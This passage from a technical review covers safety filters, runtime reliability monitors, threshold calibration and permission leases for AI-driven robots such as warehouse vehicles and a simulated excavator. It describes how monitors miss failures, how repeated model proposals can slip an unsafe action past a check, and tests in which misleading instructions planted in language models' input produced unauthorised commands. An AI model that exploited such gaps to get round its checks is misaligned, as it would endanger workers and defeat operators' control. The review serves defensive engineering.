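The filter pushed the arm into positions that rarely appeared in the training data, and π0.5 then usually failed to finish the task. The researchers solved much of this problem by changing the demonstrations without adding more. The demonstrations for "varied training" took different paths to the goal with no obstacle in the way, and those for "obstacle training" showed several ways around an obstacle.

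The π0.5 models trained on these demonstrations still needed the filter. Without it, they completed 65–80% of sponge runs with no collisions, and only 35–50% when the obstacles differed from those in training.

The 240 filtered runs in the table had no collisions, so the true rate in such scenes is probably below about 1.2% per run. The obstacle stood still, which made the scenes fairly easy for the filter. The researchers don't report how long the filter took to compute. *VLSA*, whose method they used, reports that the added computation takes about 1.86% of each control cycle, or less than a millisecond at 20 cycles a second.

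Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and any object it holds. Cameras and laser scanners build a three-dimensional map of the workspace. A program uses this map to calculate a barrier function that is zero at every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. Mapping the whole workspace at 1-centimetre resolution would have taken 262 milliseconds per update in their timing tests. They instead mapped the whole workspace at 3-centimetre resolution and only the area around the task at 1 centimetre, which took 8.5 milliseconds.

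On a physical Franka arm, π0.5 supplied new actions 10 times a second, the barrier function updated 40 times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second. The arm put a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. The researchers present this as a demonstration and give no collision rate for the physical arm.

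Their collision figures come from 1,600 simulated runs per method:

| Method | Runs without collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| *VLSA* filter, gripper end only | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues' filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Their filter cut collisions to about a third of the *VLSA* rate, but the arm did not complete more tasks safely. In some runs, the model commanded the arm to pick up an object that the filter was keeping it away from. Collisions still occurred when the sensors missed an obstacle or a held object slipped in the gripper.

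The software also deliberately removes the area around the target from the filter's map, because the filter would otherwise keep the arm away from the object it has to pick up, such as a banana. A hand that reaches into this area could disappear from the map too.

Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. In a benchmark with moving hazards, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reduced the share of runs with a collision from 66% to 27%, with little change in task success (63% and 61%). *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) used simulated obstacles that crossed their path in 1.5 seconds, so the filter needed the obstacle's new position at every control step, 20 times a second. Even a filter that computes its answer in under a millisecond may fail if its obstacle data are half a second old.

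### Comparing the methods

| | Simplex switching | Reachability during operation | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Required model** | The robot under its fallback controller | The robot, with limits on every error and disturbance | How commands change the distance to obstacles | The robot over the next few seconds |
| **Computing time** | Very short if engineers calculate the region in advance | Long, and hard to bound | Usually milliseconds | Longer than for a barrier filter |
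| **Conservatism** | Takes over early if the estimated region is small | Grows with the prediction time | Depends on the gain and margins | Low if the model is accurate |
| **Chattering** | Low with hysteresis | Possible at the edge of the safe region | Possible near the boundary, especially with a high gain | Less likely, because the robot can slow down early |
| **No safe command** | The fallback takes over while it can still recover | The monitor refuses the command and the fallback takes over | The optimisation has no solution, so the robot needs a separate fallback | The robot follows the rest of its last safe plan |

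Chattering means rapid changes in the command, which wear out motors and gears. A 1-centimetre error in the measured distance changes the speed limit by 1 centimetre per second when the gain is 1 per second, and by 10 centimetres per second when the gain is 10 per second. At the higher gain, a noisy sensor can therefore make the robot jerk.

Jäger's team prefer Simplex, partly because barrier filters chatter and must solve an optimisation problem while the robot is running. The need for optimisation is a strong objection when a robot's motion does not fit a quadratic program, because the solving time is hard to bound, but a weaker one for arms that accept speed commands. Wilkinson's team solved a filter with about 1,360 conditions in 1.35 milliseconds, a small part of their 8.5-millisecond total.

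Some designs blend the AI model's command with the fallback's instead of switching between them. This makes the motion smoother, but the two commands can cancel out. If the model steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, the averaged command can drive the robot straight into it.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Define the unsafe states in terms the robot can measure, such as distance, speed or tilt. If the danger depends on what an object is or whether the robot has permission, these methods cannot detect it without another check.
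2. Find the largest error and delay in each measurement. If nobody can put a limit on them, no filter can give a guarantee, so keep people away or rely on a rated scanner.
3. Identify a fallback and calculate where it works. For a wheeled robot that can stop anywhere, the stopping formula may be enough. For a balancing robot, finding this region may be the hardest part of the project.
4. Choose Simplex if the AI model rarely needs correction and an abrupt takeover does no harm. Delivery along a planned path is a good example.
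5. Choose a barrier filter if the robot has to keep working close to obstacles, as an arm on a cluttered table does. Include its braking limits unless it can follow speed commands almost instantly.
6. Choose a predictive filter if the robot has to act several seconds before the danger, for example with a heavy load on a slope. Use reachability analysis in advance if the robot has few moving parts and its working conditions are known.
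7. Measure the longest computing time on the actual computer with the AI model running, and specify what the robot does if the check finishes late or finds no safe command.
8. Inject faults on the real robot and increase the margins or prediction time until it stays within its limits. Then measure how often it completes its task. If the success rate collapses, retrain the model on more varied paths before considering a weaker filter.
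9. Keep the safety controller's stop independent of the filter.

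## Detecting when the AI model has become unreliable

A barrier filter can keep a robot from hitting a rack, but it can't detect that the robot is driving to the wrong pallet or that new lamps have made the camera images unlike the model's training data. To catch such problems, engineers add runtime monitors that estimate whether the AI model is still reliable. Most of these monitors are statistical or learned and have no safety rating.

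### What a monitor can observe

| Signal | Warning sign on the warehouse robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Camera images differ from the training images | The model may cope well with the change |
| Sensor disagreement | The camera puts a rack 3 metres away, the scanner 2 | Does not show which sensor is wrong |
| Model uncertainty | Two copies of the model propose different routes | Both copies can make the same mistake |
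| Action patterns | The robot keeps reversing its steering | A smooth motion can lead to the wrong place |
| Task progress | The pallet is no nearer after ten seconds | The warning may come too late |

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data, but this difference alone is a poor sign of failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) found that two out-of-distribution detectors raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs. The paper's own monitor, which measures the model's uncertainty, raised them in 19%.

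The monitor measures uncertainty by comparing how two copies of a model, trained on the same data in a different order, generate each action. It reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes it did not flag. If the 72% and the 81% cover the same runs, it missed more than a third of the failures. Extra copies improve accuracy but take time. On a real arm, two copies reached 73% and added 89 milliseconds to each run of the model, while four reached 78% and added 251 milliseconds.

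Disagreement between copies of a learned program can also expose requests that make no sense. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model sometimes generated requests for a robot to pick up a table, and the learned program that rates each action wrongly gave some of these requests a high score. Several copies of that program disagreed about ten times as much on these requests as on normal ones, so a simple threshold on disagreement could separate the two.

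The right sensor check depends on the type of fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends comparing sensors for calibration errors, health indicators for damaged or dirty hardware, and checks on timestamps and frame order for software faults. A frozen camera, for example, may send a clear image of an aisle as it looked ten seconds ago.

Before a monitor can compare two sensors, it has to convert their measurements to a common scale. *RACF* (2026), which describes a monitor for autonomous cars, uses a scale factor and an offset to align laser distances with camera distances. The paper reports that direct conversion was too unstable for laser distances to replace camera distances, so the monitor uses the laser only to detect disagreement. To find out which sensor is wrong, a monitor can predict the current scene from earlier ones and the vehicle's own motion.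 *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes this as an optional tie-breaker that treats the sensor further from the prediction as more likely to be wrong.

A monitor can also detect problems by predicting the robot's own movements. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for humanoid robots, trained on normal movements in simulation, that compares predicted and measured motion 50 times a second. With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 0.5% of simulated runs, it detected 89% of abnormal cases in 78 hardware trials.

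### False alarms, misses and warning time

Most studies rate a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Some studies compare individual time steps instead of whole runs.

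AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks runs or steps, so a buyer also needs three figures that depend on the alarm threshold:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm.
- The miss rate is the share of failed runs in which it raises none.
- The warning time is the time between the alarm and the failure.

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of its runs, and its monitor detects 90% of failures but also raises an alarm in 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the monitor will flag 18 of the 20 failures and 98 of the 980 successes. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, about 16%, will be genuine.

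The warning also has to leave time to react. The warehouse robot in Or's example takes one second to stop, so an alarm half a second before a collision is too late, although it would still count as a correct detection in an AUROC.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a detection as early only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. They date the failure from the first obvious mistake, or from the point where progress stalls so badly that someone should intervene. Their monitor reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so it would learn what leads to a failure instead of what one looks like.

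This training helped most on unfamiliar tasks. Averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%, the monitor detected 39.0% of failures in time when the test required a skill that was not in the training data, compared with 30.1% for the strongest earlier learned monitor. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, both monitors detected only about a quarter of failures in time (25.8% and 25.1%). An AI model labelled the failure times from video, which adds some uncertainty to all these results.

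### Calibrating the alarm threshold

Developers often choose a threshold by trial and error. Conformal calibration instead derives it from recorded runs and a chosen error rate. To limit false alarms to a rate *ε*:

1. Collect *N* successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Note the highest score the monitor gave in each run.
3. Sort these *N* scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the score in position *k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.

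With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, *k* is 95. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain why this works in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th-lowest recorded score. This guarantee holds even for a poor monitor, but a poor monitor will miss many failures.

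A threshold calibrated on *N* runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(*N* + 1). Römer's team calibrated each real-robot task with ten successful runs, so the lowest rate it could guarantee was about 9%.

To limit missed dangers rather than false alarms, developers calibrate the monitor with dangerous or failed runs. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that 30 dangerous examples are enough to limit misses to 5%. The paper also notes that a system that always warns would meet any limit on misses, so the false-alarm rate still matters. Feldman's team collected its examples by having a person watch a drone's flights and stop each one when it began to look unsafe.

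Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both false alarms and late or missed detections. If the monitor cannot meet both limits, their method gives no threshold, so the builder learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. The method gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the target. In the runs where it did give one, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of those runs.

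The drop on unfamiliar tasks follows from the main assumption of conformal calibration, which is that the recorded runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New lamps, a different floor or an updated model can break this assumption, and these are the changes the monitor should help to detect. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only successful runs under the original conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) treats the assumption as only approximately true for new tasks.

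*ActProbe* (2026) calibrated a monitor entirely in simulation, with a false-alarm limit of 15%, then used it on a real humanoid with objects that were not in the training runs. The monitor may still work there, but the 15% guarantee no longer applies because the conditions differ from those used for calibration. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make monitors more robust by training and calibrating them on deliberately altered runs. This should help with changes similar to those alterations.

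Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee usually applies only per run, so a warehouse robot that makes 20 runs an hour with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about one false alarm an hour. Luo and colleagues also point out that errors may be correlated. If the monitor misses a failure under the new lamps, it may miss the same failure on every robot in the building.

### SafeContract and the choice of monitor

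A monitor that works for one type of model may be useless for another. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, demonstrated this with SafeContract, a toolkit that checks a model's output without access to its internal signals. SafeContract has three main parts:

- **Limits.** Each joint has a permitted range and a maximum change between consecutive commands. The toolkit cuts back any command that exceeds them.
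- **Calibration.** Conformal calibration on expert demonstrations sets the permitted range. The maximum change comes from the 99th percentile of the changes in those demonstrations.
- **Drift detection.** A running total rises with each unusual command and falls slowly otherwise. The toolkit raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so a series of slightly odd commands can trigger it.

Each call takes less than 13 microseconds. Gupta tested three models in simulation. VQ-BeT, which selects movements from a learned set, and Diffusion Policy, which gradually refines random noise into a movement, pushed a T-shaped block to a target. ACT, which outputs chunks of continuous actions, passed a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total. The table gives the AUROC of four monitors for predicting failure.

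| Monitor | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Counting speed violations detected ACT's failures no better than chance because they were wrong movements at normal speeds. It did slightly worse than chance for Diffusion Policy, which Gupta attributes to larger, more confident movements in successful runs that broke the speed limit more often. Jerk worked well for VQ-BeT because the model jumps between stored movements, and these jumps get worse when it fails. Diffusion Policy smooths out such jumps.

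A speed limit still protects people and machinery from fast movements, whatever its AUROC. The experiment shows only that exceeding the limit is an unreliable indicator that the task is going wrong.

Gupta calls reversals of direction a "universal failure predictor", which is too strong a claim for a study of three models and two simulated tasks. The study did not test OpenVLA or π0. ACT had a different task from the other two models, so some of the differences between models may come from the task. Gupta also calculated each figure over a whole run, including anything the robot did after it had failed, so the results don't show how early an alarm would come.

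ACT's success rate fell from 62% to 56% when the limits were enforced. The drop was not statistically significant, but 50 runs in each group were too few to rule out a moderate loss.

Other monitors depend on the model's design too. One method compares the overlapping parts of consecutive action chunks, which should roughly agree if the model is reliable. *FailureSpot* (2026) could not apply this method to OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time, so there is no overlap.

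### When a good AUROC still means frequent warnings

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether OpenVLA's internal signals change shortly before it fails. They ran the model on five simulated tasks and covered part of each camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the last steps before a failure.

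In the failed runs, the best classifier distinguished the last 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A monitor based on disagreement between the model's actions scored 0.496, no better than chance. But when the researchers set an alarm threshold and ran the model on unaltered images, the best classifier still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. At 20 such runs an hour, a robot would interrupt its supervisor about 66 times.

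The threshold helps to explain the false alarms. The researchers set it so that 5% of steps in ordinary runs would exceed it, or about 20 steps in a run of 400. A warning needed two high scores in a row and was followed by a short pause, which reduced the number of warnings but did not prevent them. A threshold based on the highest score in each run, as in conformal calibration, would limit false alarms per run more directly.

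Steps just before a failure are also rare. A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), reflects how many of the flagged steps precede a failure. It was only 0.352, much less impressive than the AUROC.

Some of the warnings may have been justified, because the model failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images. The researchers also counted the warnings on the same runs they had used to set the threshold, so the figure is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. The test was also too easy, because the classifier's training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.689 when the researchers tested it, without retraining, on shifted camera images instead of covered ones.

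Mahato and Ren conclude that a test for real use needs new starting positions and seeds, separate data for setting the threshold, and measurements of false alarms, misses and usable warning time. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same evidence.

### When the model can try again

Many robot systems let the AI model propose another action if a check rejects the first. Repeated proposals can undermine a check that is reliable on any single one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. The paper is a draft (version 0.5) and contains no robot experiments.

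Suppose a check wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions, and the model proposes ten unsafe actions in turn. If the check's errors are independent, the probability that at least one action passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

With fifty proposals, the probability that at least one gets through rises to 0.92. This can happen without any bad intent, because the model only has to keep suggesting alternatives.

The probability depends on the assumption that the tests fail independently. If they all fail together, for example because they rely on the same faulty distance measurement, the probability stays at 5% however many proposals the model makes. In the worst case, each test fails in different circumstances, so the probabilities add up to 50% for ten proposals and 100% for twenty or more.

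The solution is to certify a whole set of actions. Before checking any proposal, the gate (the check that every command must pass) uses the sensor data to calculate which actions are safe. For example, it might permit any speed up to 0.8 metres per second. The 5% is now the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. Even if the model proposes fifty speeds, the gate compares them all with the same set, so the probability of executing an unsafe one is still at most 5%. Wan and colleagues prove that for a model with complete information, including about the gate's mistakes, the worst-case risk is exactly the probability that the set contains an unsafe action.

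A barrier filter also defines a set of permitted commands, so it already has this advantage if its measurements and model of the robot are correct.

The 5% applies to only one decision, and the risks of successive decisions add up. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. To keep the total risk below 10⁻⁶ per hour, each decision would need a risk below 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too low to establish with any ordinary calibration set. Wan and colleagues instead recommend estimating a range of states that contains the true state throughout the run, with a single limit on the probability of error for the entire run. The gate should then permit only actions that are safe in every state in that range. It should calculate these actions without random sampling, which would add further risk.

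The guarantee of safety over a whole run depends on several assumptions:

- **No bypass.** The no-bypass condition holds, and the model cannot influence the set with unverified information. A rule that skips the check when the model reports high confidence would break this assumption.
- **A design certificate.** Engineers have shown in advance that the permitted actions and the fallback keep the robot safe, apart from a small, known risk.
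- **A valid state estimate.** The stated error limit holds whatever the model does. Conformal calibration on one model's runs does not provide this, because another model may take the robot into different situations.
- **A single gate.** If several gates control different channels, the analysis has to be redone.

Under these assumptions, a company could replace the AI model without repeating the safety argument for the gate. It would still have to check that the new model performs its task and that the assumptions hold.

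### What no gate can decide

According to the second theorem in the draft, no gate can be both reliable and useful if the observations are the same in a safe state and an unsafe one. Suppose the sensors give identical readings whether or not a worker is standing behind a rack, and the AI model proposes to pass at full speed. A gate that approves the move 95% of the time when nobody is there will also approve it 95% of the time when the worker is there.

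Often the readings differ slightly. If *α* is the probability of permitting something unsafe, *β* the probability of refusing the safe action, and *δ* a measure of how different the readings are (0 if identical, 1 if always distinguishable), then

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

With *δ* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.05, the risk *α* is at least 0.65. This limit comes from the data, so no monitor can get below it by analysing the data differently. The paper is a draft, but the proof is a few lines long and readers can check it.

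The robot can still operate safely. The builder can put up a barrier to keep people from standing behind the rack, or add a sensor that covers the space. The robot can also pass slowly enough to stop if someone steps out, which is safe whether or not anyone is there. If no useful action is safe in both cases, the fallback has to take over.

### Matching the response to the warning

An unrated monitor should only make the robot more cautious. How strongly the robot should respond depends on the evidence for a problem and the consequences of a false alarm.

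**Lowering the speed** makes sense even on weak evidence, such as unfamiliar images or a slight disagreement between sensors, because a false alarm delays the robot only slightly. Amazon's proposed supervisor would slow the robot in response to unfamiliar inputs. A lower speed gives other checks more time, but it doesn't help if the robot is taking the wrong pallet.

**Requesting help** from a human supervisor suits problems that a person can judge better than the robot, such as which of two pallets an order refers to. The robot must be able to wait safely, and the supervisor needs current images and measurements. False alarms must be rare enough for the supervisor to handle. If each of 100 robots raises one false alarm an hour and each alarm takes two minutes to clear, the site needs more than three people to clear them.

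**Invoking the fallback** is appropriate when failure seems close, when the monitor loses an essential sensor, when the gate can find no safe action, or when the model's proposals keep failing. In the last case, further retries may only give an unsafe proposal more chances to pass. The fallback must work from the robot's current state without depending on the component that has become unreliable. For example, a robot that has lost its camera needs a fallback that can stop it without camera images.

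A monitor can also escalate its response as the problem worsens. The monitor in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026), designed for an autonomous racing car, compares each sensor reading with a prediction. A moderate discrepancy puts the car into a degraded mode. The car makes an emergency stop if the discrepancy exceeds a critical limit for one essential sensor, or for satellite and laser positioning at the same time. Requiring both positioning systems to be wrong avoids needless stops, but the car must still operate safely when only one fails.

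Podolinsky and colleagues suggest choosing the response based on the predicted type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. Their monitor narrows each failure to three likely types, and a builder could prepare for the most dangerous of them. In their demonstrations, the robot paused, received a correction and then completed its task. They did not measure how often these corrections work, so stopping or asking for help is still the better-supported response.

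## Tying permission to a specific motion

Barrier filters and reliability monitors cannot enforce the shift manager's closure of aisle 7, but a permission check can. Approval for "drive to bay 4" is too broad, because the robot might take another route, set off a minute late, or still be driving when the manager closes the aisle. The builder can guard against all three by tying each permission to one exact motion and checking the permission until the robot has stopped.

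### The procedure

Heydari Shahna and colleagues worked out such a procedure for their simulated excavator. On the warehouse robot, it would run as follows:

1. The operator states the limits in a contract, such as the areas the robot may enter, the tasks it may do and its top speed. Within these limits, the operator grants a permission that expires and that the operator can withdraw at any time.
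2. The AI model proposes a task, a destination and a speed. Conventional software, which the model cannot alter, turns the proposal into an exact trajectory.
3. A gateway, the program that controls access to the motion controller, compares the proposal with the contract. A separate check tests the trajectory against the robot's physical limits.
4. If both checks pass, the gateway issues a single-use lease for this trajectory.
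5. At dispatch, when the trajectory goes to the motion controller, the gateway checks that the permission is still valid, that the trajectory is the approved one and that the robot has not moved too far since the approval. It then marks the lease as used.
6. While the robot moves, a monitor keeps checking the permission and the robot's distance from the trajectory. If either check fails, the robot makes a planned stop.
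7. To resume, the robot needs a new lease, even if the manager has already reopened the aisle.

Tying permission to a specific motion suits machines that carry out complete, predictable skills, such as swinging a bucket to a dump site. It is harder to apply to a vision-language-action model like π0, which produces a new chunk of actions every half second. The gateway could issue a lease for each chunk, but the excavator software took a median of 0.7 seconds per skill just to calculate how much drift to allow. A builder could instead tie the lease to a corridor, a top speed and a time limit, and refuse any chunk that breaks those limits. This is weaker than approving an exact trajectory, because the model may make any motion within them.

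### What a lease contains

The excavator's lease includes hashes of the action, the trajectory, the machine's position at approval and the contract. It also includes the operator's permission, the allowed drift, the times of issue and expiry, and a random number that identifies the lease.

A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Moving a single waypoint in a trajectory changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different trajectory with the same hash. The gateway can therefore identify a trajectory of thousands of numbers by a code of, say, 32 bytes.

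Hashing works only if every program writes the data the same way. "1.2" and "1.20" are the same speed but have different hashes. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gateway for software agents that first converts each request to a standard form. In the company's own test on one workstation, 10,000 runs produced a single hash. Its tests covered actions such as sending email and changing databases, so they provide no evidence about moving machines.

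A message authentication code (MAC) protects the lease against forgery, which a checksum cannot do. The gateway calculates the code from the lease's contents and a secret key, so anyone who changes the expiry time, for example, would need the key to calculate a matching code.

Expiry and single use guard against genuine leases being used at the wrong time. Without them, a program could store yesterday's lease for aisle 7 and reuse it today.

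Each motion should also depend on exactly one lease, a rule that *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states for AI agents in general. Suppose one lease allows the robot to carry a pallet of solvent to bay 4 and another allows it to drive empty through aisle 7. If the gateway could combine them, the robot might carry the solvent through aisle 7, which nobody approved.

### The gap between checking and acting

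A permission can change between the last check and the start of the motion. For example, the gateway might confirm that aisle 7 is open, and the manager might close it 20 milliseconds later. If the wheels start 30 milliseconds after that, the robot has a valid approval but sets off into a closed aisle. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race.

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on an emulated assembly line. A planner sent a command to restart the conveyor, and an operator paused the line up to 200 milliseconds later. The researchers' software, XAIR, checked a copy of the line's state just before releasing the command, while the line's controller held the original. The table compares the results with and without a further check in the controller.

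| Check in the controller | Restarted a paused line | Restarted after a pause that had already ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| The line is running | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| The line's version number is unchanged | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The second check fails when an operator pauses the line to clear a jam and then resumes it. The line is running again, so a restart command from before the jam still goes through. The third check uses a version number, which the controller increases whenever the line's state changes. Each command carries the number that was current when XAIR checked it, and the controller refuses the command if the number has changed since.

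The length of the gap is a more useful measurement than the failure counts, because the 567 failures depend on when the researchers chose to pause the line and the counts of zero follow from the design. At least half of the pauses went unnoticed when they followed the command by 6 to 16 milliseconds on a fast network, 20 to 40 milliseconds on a local wireless network, and 160 milliseconds or more on a long-distance link.

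D'Agati and colleagues conclude that the last check should happen in the controller that holds the original state, in the same program cycle that starts the motion. This works for a conveyor, but the record of closed aisles is usually in the warehouse management system, and the robot has only a copy. A check at dispatch can't completely rule out that the copy is out of date, so the robot also has to check during the motion.

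*NavGPT-3* (2026) describes a navigation system that uses version numbers on the robot. The number rises whenever the system revokes or replaces a permission to move. Waypoints queued before a pause carry the old number, so they cannot take effect afterwards.

The version number should cover only what the motion depends on. If it changed whenever someone moved a pallet in the building, the gateway would refuse many valid commands. The expected share of valid commands refused is roughly the number of updates per second multiplied by the delay between the two readings. With 100 updates a second and 8.6 milliseconds between readings, this gives 86%, and the researchers measured 99% on a small embedded computer. When the number covered only the relevant state, no valid command failed because of unrelated updates.

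Fast-changing measurements need one more refinement. A command that required a pressure to stay below a limit failed in 37% of trials because the pressure kept changing slightly, even though it never reached the limit. The researchers solved this by raising the version number only when the pressure crossed the limit.

How often a command becomes outdated depends at least as much on how the plant schedules its work as on how long the command waits. In one factory's production log, fewer than 1% of decisions became outdated within a minute, unless the planner made them at the moment a machine became free. After an hour, 5–43% were outdated, depending on when the planner made them. State that changes quickly, such as whether a line is paused, can make a command outdated within milliseconds. A command that relies on such state therefore needs a fresh check even if it is sent immediately, and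 so does one that has waited for a supervisor's approval.

### Checks at approval and at dispatch

The excavator study shows the effects of an incomplete recheck at dispatch. Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested 14 versions of their gateway on its command interface, without moving a machine. Each version received the 552 attacks mentioned earlier and 120 harmless requests.

| What the gateway checked | Unauthorised motions dispatched |
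|---|---|
| Nothing, or physical limits only | 504 |
| Mission limits, with or without physical limits | 240 |
| Everything at approval, but only the lease's authenticity, expiry and single use at dispatch | 120 |
| Everything at approval and again at dispatch | 0 |

The complete gateway also accepted all 120 harmless requests. Its calls took a median of 0.5 milliseconds per case and 2.58 milliseconds at the 95th percentile.

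The 120 failures matter most to a builder, because a genuine, unexpired and unused lease may look like enough proof of permission. In these cases, the operator had withdrawn permission after approval, someone had swapped the contract or target, or the machine's state had changed.

Another version required the machine to be in exactly the same state at dispatch as at approval. It blocked every attack but refused 24 of the 120 harmless requests because the tool had drifted by 4 millimetres, which was within the 10 millimetres the researchers had set as acceptable. In separate simulations with a full bucket, the machine drifted slightly before all 52 delayed dispatches, so this version would have refused them all.

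For these simulations, the complete gateway calculated the allowed drift, *ρ*, from the trajectory:

*ρ* = *m* − *v*Δ*t*/2

Here *m* is the smallest margin, expressed as an angle, between the planned motion and the limits of the joints and hydraulic cylinders. The second term allows for movement between the points where the software tests the trajectory, with *v* as the highest joint speed and Δ*t* as the time between points. The result was about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, while the largest drift before dispatch was 0.0033 radians.

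This tolerance keeps the machine within its own limits but doesn't ensure that it stays within the edges of the site. If the excavator's swing joint were off by 0.1 radians, a bucket 8 metres from the centre would be 0.8 metres to one side. A builder who has to respect an exact boundary needs a smaller tolerance or a target further inside the permitted area.

The zero in the last row covers only the kinds of attack the researchers thought of. They also ran an automated search that adapted its attacks to the gateway's replies. The search never succeeded in 5,120 attempts against the complete gateway, but it succeeded in every campaign against all the other versions except the one that required an exact match.

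A simpler gateway may be enough if the only concern is a planner that follows instructions from the wrong source. The researchers placed misleading instructions in the input text of two small language models. Without a gateway, almost every affected request led to an unauthorised command. A gateway that checked mission and physical limits blocked all of these commands. The lease mainly adds protection against substitutions and changes after approval.

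### Withdrawing permission during the motion

In the next tests, the simulated excavator was already carrying soil when the operator closed the dump site. Most methods were tested in 40 runs, covering four digging cases with ten closing times each. The dumping phase began 11.3 seconds after dispatch.

| Response to the closure | Most soil in the closed site | Peak swing torque, share of nominal limit | Time to settle |
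|---|---|---|---|
| None after dispatch | 1.23 m³ | – | – |
| Freeze the motion | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 6.3 s |
| Planned stop | 0.51 m³ | – | – |
| Planned stop with the bucket curled back | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 2.1 s |

Without supervision, the excavator dumped its full load in the closed site. With supervision every 10 milliseconds, it dropped nothing there if the site closed before dumping began, whether it froze or made the complete planned stop. If the site closed during dumping, some soil was already in the air, and 0.33 cubic metres, or several hundred kilograms, landed there even with the complete planned stop.

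Freezing, in which the controller suddenly commands every joint to hold its current position, kept the most soil in the bucket. But when the site closed while the loaded arm was swinging, the swing drive reached its torque limit and the arm swung back by 24.9 degrees.

The planned stop instead starts from the current position, speed and acceleration and brings all joints smoothly to rest. The software tries longer and longer stopping times, from 0.5 to 8 seconds, until it finds one that keeps the joints and cylinders within their limits. It also curls the bucket back to hold the load.

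The soil figures come from closures during dumping and the torque figures from closures during the swing, so the study doesn't establish that one response is best throughout. A builder could freeze the motion during dumping and use the planned stop during the swing, but the researchers did not test this combination.

The arm also needs room to make a planned stop. It swung as much as 33 degrees before stopping, which at a reach of 8 metres would move the bucket 4.6 metres. The permission monitor would stop the arm too late to protect anyone standing in that arc, so a safety function needs to protect them.

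All these figures come from simulation, and the simulator paused the excavator while the software calculated the stop, which took a median of 142 milliseconds. A real machine would keep moving during the calculation, so the calculated stop would start from a position the machine had already left. The warehouse robot, moving at 1.2 metres per second, would travel 17 centimetres in that time. A builder has to either predict where the machine will be when the calculation ends or prepare the stops in advance.

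The study rules out direct access to the actuators and assumes that an attacker cannot tamper with the gateway, its clock or its measurements. The excavator's base also stood still throughout. The results therefore support the sequence of checks but don't show how well it would work on a building site.

### Planned exits for withdrawn permission

A robot with a pallet halfway off the rack cannot cancel the task and restore the previous state, as an office program often can with a half-finished transaction. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping partway can create its own risks, and that withdrawn permission differs from a fault or a hazard.

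| Event | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A person enters the protective zone | The safety controller stops the robot |
| Fault | The camera fails | A fallback that doesn't need the camera takes over |
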